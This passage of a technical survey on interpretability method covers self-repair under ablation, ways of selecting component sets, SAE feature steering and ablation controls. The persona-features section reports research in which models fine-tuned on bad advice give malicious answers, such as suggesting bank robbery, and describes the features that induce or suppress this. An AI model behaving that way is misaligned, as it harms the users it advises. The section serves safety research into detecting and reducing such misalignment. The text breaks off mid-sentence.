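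McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts about facts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the replacement lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least as much, because it could also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less.

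They call this the Hydra effect. Dropout during training might seem a likely cause, but this model's developers didn't use it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

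Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step. If it divides the stream by $s$ before the ablation and by $s'$ afterwards, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so $s'$ is smaller than $s$ and everything that remains grows. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the existing logit gains 0.30 and the lost contribution costs 0.51, for a net fall of only 0.21. (The numbers are invented.)

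Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value also affects how normalisation responds. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, ablation reduced the normalisation divisor 91% of the time with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

Repair can also come from later components that had been offsetting the ablated one. Suppose P adds 1.0 to the margin and N responds to P by subtracting 0.7. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the margin falls by only 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.65 for P and −0.35 for N. If N subtracted 0.7 regardless of P, ablating P would lower the margin by the full 1.0. The direct effects are 1.0 and −0.7 in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two cases alone.

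Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a noticeable part of a head's direct effect. For one head, the neuron that compensated most replaced at least 10% of the effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons that compensated tended to differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a fixed list would miss many of the compensating neurons.

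The Mary-and-John task involves both kinds of repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally make the right name less likely. When the copying heads are removed, these two attend less to the names and suppress them less. The backup heads attend more to the names and copy them.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it first appears, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate leaves them near the top of the list. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. To find backups, a researcher can ablate the top-ranked component, recompute the direct effects of all later components, and add any whose effects changed to the candidates for joint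 ablation.

### Layers that correct each other

Cancellation also happens without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity typically between −0.15 and −0.3 and as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly had unrelated or similar outputs.

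If the outputs of two adjacent layers have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The later layer seems to be responding to the earlier one, because when Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. The pattern emerges during training, and OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through but had begun to show it by 21%.

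The cosine covers the whole output vector, so it doesn't measure how much of a component's effect on the margin survives. Some directions were cancelled almost completely and a smaller group was reinforced, so we can't correct for this by reducing every direct effect by a fifth. We may therefore need to consider a component with a large direct effect together with the parts of the next layer that respond to it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

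### Facts recalled from several weak sources

Some answers depend on many contributions, each too weak to produce the answer alone. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b and identifies four groups of components that write to the last token.

| Group | What it promotes on the Colosseum prompt | Share of the correct answer's logit, all prompts | Rise in loss without its direct effect, country prompts |
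|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% | 250% |
| Relation heads | many countries | 24% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | both of these | 27% | 375% |
| MLP layers | many countries | 30% | 207% |

The shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answer, and how much it rose varied with the kind of fact. For questions about which sport somebody plays, removing the subject heads' direct effect raised the loss by 17%, while removing the MLP layers' direct effect raised it by 483%.

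Most of these components don't determine the answer on their own. Relation heads promote Italy along with many other countries, largely regardless of the subject. Subject heads can retrieve facts irrelevant to the question, such as "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Italy ranks first because it fits both the subject and the relation, so every group promotes it.

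Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is yes if the total is above 1.5. The total for 12 is 2. Removing either circuit lowers it to 1, which changes the answer, and removing both lowers it to 0. The effects on the total add exactly, but the effects on accuracy don't, because the model needs both circuits to answer correctly. Whether a set looks additive can therefore depend on the output measure.

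The relation heads help make the answer a country, but they promote both "Italy" and "Spain", so the margin between the two would not show their contribution.

The shares add up partly because Chughtai and colleagues measured direct effects, which add by construction once the normalisation is fixed. They ablated only the direct path to the output, to avoid self-repair. They found that different groups each supply part of the answer, but this doesn't show that the total effects of ablating those groups would add. The dataset is also small, with 106 prompts and only seven for the country question in the table.

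The groups are less independent in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attended only to the words of the relation. Blocking attention from those words back to the subject made the head promote the same set of sports for everyone. An earlier head had evidently moved information about the person to the relation words. Ablating a subject head in this model could therefore also weaken a relation head.

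### How many of a group's neurons are necessary

In a 2026 essay called *Neural networks are already clean*, the interpretability company Goodfire described a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film. With the 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. As Yavuz points out, this comparison shows that the group matters, but not how many of its neurons are needed or whether other neurons would have the same effect.

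To investigate this in smaller models, Yavuz wrote 20 questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions that each of three models answered well enough. For each model and question, Yavuz chose twelve MLP neurons, partly by measured and partly by estimated effect, and replaced their activations with their activations on the intermediate question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

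An answer "flipped" if the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one. Twelve random neurons never caused a flip. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each chosen group.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
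| Median smallest subset, over the flipped questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance explained by adding single effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Joint effect as a share of the sum (slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough. The neurons' individual effects predicted most of the differences between subsets, although a subset's effect was typically only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold, so the shortfall seems to come from small interactions across many pairs. However, the limited numerical precision of the calculations could hide small interactions.

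Choosing neurons largely by their individual effects may also make additivity look more common than it is. A neuron that acts only in combination with others has almost no effect alone, so it would rarely be among the twelve.

The non-overlapping subsets can each flip the answer without being backups for each other. Suppose the margin is 1 and each of twelve neurons lowers it by 0.3, with additive effects. Any four lower it by 1.2, which is enough to flip the answer, so the twelve contain three non-overlapping sets that can each flip it. The larger the margin, the fewer such sets there are. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. This comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen.

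Part of the effect was also general disruption. Replacing the activations with those from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how neurons combine to change an answer than of whether these neurons represent Simba. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so we don't know how many of those were necessary either.

### Four ways to pick a set

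The quickest method is top-$k$ selection, which scores every component once and keeps the $k$ highest. With attribution patching on 300 pairs of prompts, this takes about as much compute as 1,200 forward passes, whatever $k$ is. Arora and colleagues chose their subject–verb agreement circuit with this kind of ranking, and the circuit's near-perfect scores show that overlap doesn't always ruin the result.

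**Greedy addition with re-scoring.** Here the researcher adds one component at a time:

1. Score all the components and intervene on the best one.
2. Keep that intervention in place and score the others again.
3. Add the best of these, and repeat until the set has $k$ members.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, greedy addition picks A and then C, because B would add only 0.2 once A is in the set. It can also detect components that strengthen each other. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that copies a value $x$ into two units and multiplies them. Suppose $x$ is 1. One intervention adds 1 to $x$ before the copying, and another adds 2 to one of the copies. Gradients at the original values predict an effect of 2 for each, or 4 in total. If we change the copy first and then recompute the gradient,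 the predicted effect of changing $x$ rises to 4. The new total of 6 is much closer to the true effect of 7.

With gradient estimates, each round takes about as much compute as three forward passes per pair of prompts. Choosing 200 neurons one at a time on 300 pairs therefore takes the equivalent of about 180,000 forward passes, compared with 1,200 for top $k$. Adding 20 neurons per round reduces this to about 9,000, but the effects of neurons added in the same round may overlap.

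When either of two components suffices for a behaviour, ablating only one has no effect, so greedy addition has no basis for its first choice. Starting from a fully ablated model and restoring components solves that problem, since restoring either one brings back the behaviour. But restoring the other then adds nothing, so the method leaves it out and the circuit is faithful but incomplete. A researcher who needs a complete circuit should ablate the finished set and repeat the search on what remains.

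**Learned masks.** This method chooses all the components together. Each component gets a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its original activation with a replacement:

$$\hat a_i = z_i a_i + (1 - z_i)\tilde a_i.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to keep the output close to the original, with a penalty on their sum so that most fall to zero. The components whose values stay near 1 form the set. Training requires many forward and backward passes, and changing the strength of the penalty usually means training again. Mueller and colleagues found that learned masks and gradient-based scores did best of the circuit-finding methods on their benchmark. A mask can account for interactions that a ranking misses, but the penalty also tends to remove one of two duplicate components.

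**Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI).** Ernst and colleagues designed this method to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without giving it examples. It intervenes on single coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, which they call neurons, at the last token of the prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Find each neuron's average change in activation between prompts without examples and prompts with ten examples.
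2. Multiply that change by a modified gradient, similar to the one in RelP, to estimate the effect of adding it.
3. Start with the $n$ neurons that have the largest estimated effects.
4. Recompute the gradient with these interventions in place, adjust their strengths, and keep at most $n$ neurons. Repeat for up to 50 steps.

A neuron can enter or leave the set at each step, whereas greedy addition never removes one. The search runs from ten starting points, for up to 500 steps in total. With 100 training prompts, that could take 50,000 forward and backward passes, not counting the extra runs needed to choose the size of each step.

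The table gives average percent accuracy on new prompts without examples. Ernst and colleagues used six "extractive" tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, and six "abstractive" tasks, where it generally doesn't. The large sets contain 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, depending on the model.

| Model and tasks | No intervention | Top 64 | DSI, 64 neurons | Top k, large set | DSI, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
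| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 2 | 66 | 89 | 84 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 28 | 73 | 98 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 4 | 53 | 87 | 80 | 89 |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 3 | 65 | 98 | 83 | 99 |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 1 | 72 | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 12 | 74 | 96 | 85 | 99 |

The choice of method matters more when the set has to be small. DSI improved on the simple ranking by 14 to 34 percentage points with 64 neurons, and by 1 to 16 points with the large sets.

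However, some of the improvement may come from DSI giving each neuron its own strength, whereas the top-$k$ version multiplied all of the changes by one shared factor. A fairer comparison would keep the top 64 neurons and tune their strengths separately, but Ernst and colleagues don't report one. They do show that the two methods choose substantially different neurons. On the translation task in Llama, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects lowered the correct answer's logit when changed alone, so part of the problem with top $k$ was inaccurate scores rather than interactions.

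Selecting the top $k$ components and then testing them jointly is a reasonable way to get a first explanation of a behaviour. If their joint effect is well below the sum of their individual effects, re-scoring is worth the extra compute. DSI is more suitable for changing the output with very few neurons.

### How many components to keep

A fixed minimum score can remove most of a behaviour that depends on many weak components. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. Suppose a similar rule sets the minimum at 0.5% of a margin of 4.0, which is 0.02. If five neurons contribute 0.4 each and a thousand contribute 0.002 each, the rule keeps the five and drops the thousand, which together contribute half the margin. The ten small neurons in the thirteen-neuron example are a milder case of the same problem.

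It's better to choose $k$ by the effect of the whole set:

1. Decide how much of the behaviour the set must account for, such as a faithfulness of at least 0.9 and a completeness of at most 0.1.
2. Test the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, using prompts that played no part in the ranking.
3. At each size, measure the margin with only the set kept and again with only the set ablated. Do the same for random sets with the same number of components in each layer.
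4. Choose the smallest size that meets both targets.

Ablating everything outside a set measures what the rest of the model contributes, which testing only the set's members can't do. It takes one run per prompt and captures the combined effect of all the weak components, even if each effect is too small to measure separately. If the set misses only the completeness target, the model probably contains backups, and the search should continue with the current set ablated. If faithfulness rises above 1, the set probably omits components that suppress the answer.

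If the aim is only to flip an answer, we can start from the single effects. Suppose the margin is 4 and the largest effects are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first five add up to 4.6, but if the joint effect is only 80% of the sum, as it was on average in Yavuz's experiments, those five neurons lower the margin by 3.7 and we need the sixth. The 80% comes from three small models, so we would still have to test the set directly.

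The right set size also depends on the behaviour. In a discussion of *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the post's author says that about five neurons in late layers were sometimes enough to flip a decision, while more distributed behaviours needed larger sets. The post also reports that gradient estimates identified good candidates but overestimated the effect of larger interventions.

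If the set needs thousands of neurons to meet the targets, adding more will make it more complete but no easier to understand. The neurons may together form one direction or a few SAE features, so the researcher should try those as components and repeat the ranking. If they don't give a smaller set either, the behaviour is widely distributed among the components tested, and a list of the top twenty would be misleading.

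## Choosing features to steer what a model writes

Unlike explaining a single prediction, steering free text requires moving the text towards a concept over many tokens while keeping it fluent. There is usually no single correct answer from which to compute a margin. Researchers often start from a dictionary of SAE features, each with a short description based on the text that activates it. They pick the feature whose description fits the concept, but this often fails.

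An SAE feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and an output vector, which determines what later layers receive. Descriptions of a feature mostly reflect its encoder weights, while steering uses its output vector. Suppose a feature in an early layer is active on the word "primary". Later layers can use it to predict what comes next, such as "school". Amplifying the feature then makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary", which is different from making it write "primary".

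### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They first use the *logit lens* to find the tokens that each feature's output vector points to. This technique applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the vector, skipping any layers in between. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest values.

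For the *input score*, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most activating token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $\ell$ is the list of 20, the score is the share of $T$ that appears on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the *output score*, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by ten times the largest SAE activation on that prompt. Let $r$ be the best rank that any listed token reaches among the model's predictions, $p$ that token's probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

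$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is above 0.999. The output score is therefore close to the rise in probability of the best-placed token on the list.

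One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has a list full of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. After "She saw a", weak steering has no visible effect, medium steering produces a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has a list full of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength makes the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. If the steering is too strong, the model only repeats "hair".

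The "primary" feature affects the output by making the model write "school". Its output score is close to zero, presumably because "school" isn't on its list of tokens. A feature with a low output score doesn't promote the tokens its own vector points to, but it may still affect the output in other ways.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both tended to promote words that often accompany the concept. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

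Computing an output score took about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring all 16,384 features in a dictionary would take about 27 hours. That is practical for one layer, but a researcher with a concept in mind would normally score only a few candidate features.

### What the filter adds on AxBench

In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in the continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Features in late layers averaged about 0.8, so layer alone doesn't explain the higher average among high-scoring features.

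But the output score and this count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes one of these tokens likely right after a neutral prompt will probably also make the model write them in longer text, whether or not they represent the concept a user wants. The result is good evidence that a one-token test predicts how often these tokens appear in longer text, but weak evidence that the feature steers the model towards a concept.

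AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A separate language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent text about the concept still scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
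|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE steering, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method, published result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20, the score for SAE steering rose from 0.191 to 0.546, but 29% of that increase came from rerunning the method without the filter. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for 75%. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. They didn't rerun the other methods, which might also have scored higher under the same conditions, so the comparison with ReFT-r1 is uncertain. The fairest estimate of the filter's effect is the improvement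 over the rerun, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Even with the filter, SAE steering scored only about half as high as asking for the concept in the prompt.

AxBench answers most of the objection about shared tokens, because the rating model judges the text against a description of the concept and doesn't use the list. But the list still affects the steering strength, which Arad and colleagues chose for each feature by dividing its count of listed tokens by the text's perplexity. If a feature's list doesn't match its concept, this rule may give a poor strength, which would put features with low output scores at a disadvantage.

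A more serious limitation is that the filter removes concepts from the average along with their features. Suppose steering scores 0.8 on four concepts and 0.1 on six others, for an average of 0.38. Dropping the six raises the average to 0.8, although steering works no better on any concept. The published results for the other methods cover every concept, and Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain at each threshold. The experiment shows that the output score predicts which features will steer well, but not that a researcher who needs one particular concept can find a good feature for it.

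### Selectors that don't use the token list

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, also amplify one feature after a neutral prompt, but they measure how much the model's confidence changes, whichever tokens it favours. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, then

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{original}}.$$

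They use $k = 1$, so only the top token counts. If its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They rank features by the absolute value of this change.

They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them on AxBench with 100 concepts per SAE.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
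| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new score beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% on these averages, all below the paper's headline figure of 52.52%. Some of this advantage may come from the procedure, because Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the best after measuring steering. The smallest sets contained a single feature, so the best of several sets could look good partly by chance. The score also doesn't depend on which token a feature makes almost certain, so a feature that does this for a comma ranks as high as one that does it for "hair".

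The same study measured a feature's interpretability by how well a language model could use its description to predict which passages activate it. SAEs with more interpretable features steered somewhat better (rank correlation 0.298). The modest correlation fits the distinction between input and output scores, since the description covers only what activates a feature. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation disappears after selection (−0.069), but that figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with how well the selected features steer.

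Many steering methods combine a hundred or more SAE features. They rank features by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation between toxic and polite text, and add the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that steering stopped improving or got worse as $k$ grew from 100 to 1,500. They then took a set of 100 features, kept the top 50, and replaced the other 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original. A few wins in 32 attempts could easily happen by chance, so this mainly suggests that the ranking contains little information about which features near the cut-off are worth keeping.

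Liu and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is part of the cause, because some features that share a concept may rank low even though they steer in the same direction as the top-ranked ones. Their method keeps fewer top-ranked features and fills the remaining places with the features whose output vectors are most similar to theirs, applied at reduced strength. The gains were usually small. Across two models, three tasks and four ranking statistics, the success rate rose by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic with features ranked by mean activation difference. In a separate test, adding similar features worked better than adding random ones from the same pool, so similarity does help.

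Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) tried to predict how strongly a feature needs steering without running the model. They looked for the smallest multiple of a feature's output vector that raised the share of refusals by 10 percentage points, and compared it with the average cosine between that vector and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours generally needed smaller multiples. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.19 to −0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

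This is probably because steering one feature also moves features whose directions overlap with it, so if these neighbours also promote refusal, they help the model reach the threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

The prediction is too rough to set a steering strength. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in the required strength, partly because the study tested only eight positive strengths. In Qwen3-8B the overall correlation was positive, so features in crowded regions were more likely to miss the threshold altogether. The study covers only refusals, which it counted with a keyword list that missed more than 40% of them.

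### Activation values for detection, gradients for intervention

A researcher can also construct a direction for a concept instead of picking one from a dictionary. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of doing this on 15 tasks in ten language models. Its examples contrast two possible words in the same context, such as "she" and "he".

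Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages differences in activation values, while GRADIEND trains a network with a single hidden unit on gradients with respect to the model's weights. These existing methods differ in both their signal (activation values or gradients) and their estimator (an average or a trained network). If one steers better, comparing the two can't show which difference is the reason, so Drechsel and Herbold tested every combination of signal and estimator.

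| Signal | Average of the differences | Trained network with one hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation values | CAA | ACTIEND |
| Gradients with respect to activations | CAGA | AGIEND |
| Gradients with respect to weights | CGA | GRADIEND |

Methods differ only in their signal within a column and only in their estimator within a row. The middle row also separates whether a method uses gradients from where it intervenes. CAGA and CAA both add a vector to the activations, while the methods in the bottom row change the model's weights.

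The detection score measured how well a direction separated the concept from neutral text and from competing concepts. The intervention score was the average change in the target word's probability when the model was steered towards the concept and away from it. The steering strength was limited so that the model's general language score stayed above 99% of its original value.

CAA was best at detection, and CGA had the largest average effect when used to intervene. CAGA had about twice the effect of CAA, so most of the advantage of gradients doesn't depend on editing weights. Replacing the average with a trained network made detection worse for all three signals. It improved intervention with activation values, but usually not with gradients. SAE features had the smallest average effect.

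The first-order formula for a component's effect suggests why. The loss here is minus the log probability of the target word, and the difference between two words' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Subtracting the gradient for "he" from the gradient for "she" therefore gives the gradient of the margin with the sign reversed. For a small step of a given length, the estimated effect is largest along the margin's gradient. Differences in activation values instead show how the activations vary with the word.

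For example, suppose the activations for the two words differ by (4, 0.5) and the gradient of the margin is (0.1, 0.8). A step of length 1 along the activation difference changes the margin by 0.20, while a step of the same length along the gradient changes it by 0.81. For detection the order is reversed, since the two words are 4.0 apart along the activation difference but only 1.0 apart along the gradient. (The numbers are invented.)

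Some of the gap may come from measuring the signals at different positions in the text. The model's activations are identical until it processes "she" or "he", so CAA has to use activations at the word itself. Steering has to act earlier, at the position where the model predicts the word, which is also where CAGA takes its gradients. Choosing SAE features from activations at the earlier position raised their average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although this check covered SAE features rather than CAA.

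The intervention score also favours gradients because it measures the probability of the same kind of target word used to compute them. Drechsel and Herbold didn't test longer texts, so it is unclear whether gradient directions would also do better on a benchmark like AxBench. CAGA's advantage over CAA largely disappeared when they used all layers together instead of choosing one. These limits matter more to someone who wants several paragraphs in a new style than to someone who wants to change one word.

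### Persona features as a two-stage selection

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice in one narrow field can make it behave maliciously in general. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million SAE features in the middle layer of GPT-4o for those that control this behaviour.

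1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much it increased across nine fine-tuned models.
2. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each of them at a fixed strength.
3. They adjusted the strength for the most promising features so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers.
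4. They steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to check that the same features could reduce misalignment.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", ranked 10th by increase in activation. The other nine ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A shortlist of ten would have kept only one of these ten features, and a shortlist of 100 would have kept four. The increase in activation was useful for discarding more than 99.9% of the dictionary, but it was a poor guide to which of the remaining features would steer the model.

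In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to four open models. They compared each model fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features related only to the subject would largely cancel out. They read the descriptions of the 200 features that shifted most in each field, chose about 30 per model, and steered with those features. Of the 126 chosen features, 25 produced misaligned but coherent answers. The size of a feature's shift didn't correlate with its steering effect in any of the models.

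Descriptions of what activates each feature did help improve the shortlists, although four out of five features chosen this way still failed. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same shortlists. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

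### What successful steering leaves open

If amplifying a feature makes the original model give malicious answers, that feature is sufficient to produce them at the strength used, but fine-tuning may work through different features. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice reached at most 35%. Steering can push a feature far beyond its usual range or activate a mechanism that is normally inactive, as with the dormant directions described earlier.

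Reducing the behaviour in the fine-tuned model is better evidence than inducing it, and the two tests can give different results. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently reduce it in the fine-tuned versions. Even a successful reduction isn't conclusive. SAE activations can't be negative, so subtracting a large multiple of a feature's vector can produce a state that the SAE could never represent with that feature. The subtraction may also suppress the behaviour by counteracting some other cause. Setting the feature back to its value before fine-tuning would better test whether its increase is responsible.

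Features also differ in the kind of misbehaviour they cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. None of the ten features reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning probably changes several features together, and a single steering score can't show how they combine. The researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the features drive behaviour, and suggest studying the circuits involved.

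Steering alone also cannot show that the named feature is responsible for the effect. Khan's results suggest that a push along one vector often works partly through its neighbours, and an SAE's output vector may also overlap with directions that the dictionary leaves out. A failed attempt is ambiguous too, because a feature like "primary" can contribute to normal predictions without making the model write about its concept. Someone who only wants different text can judge a feature by the text it produces, including any side effects. A researcher who wants to use the feature to explain a behaviour also has to show that it is active when the behaviour occurs without steering, and that replacing its ordinary value changes the behaviour.

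## Testing whether the chosen set explains the behaviour

If ablating a chosen set of components lowers the margin, the set still might not explain the behaviour. Ablating any set of the same size might lower the margin by a similar amount, or the intervention might have been unusually large. The set might also matter only on the prompts used to choose it, or every task might depend on it. Each of these possibilities needs a separate test.

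Before interpreting an ablation result, researchers should check that the code ablates the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, after the block had already mixed the heads together. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of correct ablation, and the two top-five rankings shared no heads.

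### Random sets from the same layers

The basic control is to ablate random sets that have the same number of components in each layer as the chosen set. If ablating them does as much damage as ablating the chosen set, the layers matter but the particular components may not.

Huang used this control on a task in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. Zeroing one of the five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Huang averaged the effects of single heads, so this doesn't test the five as a set.

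If $k$ out of $B$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen one, the p-value is

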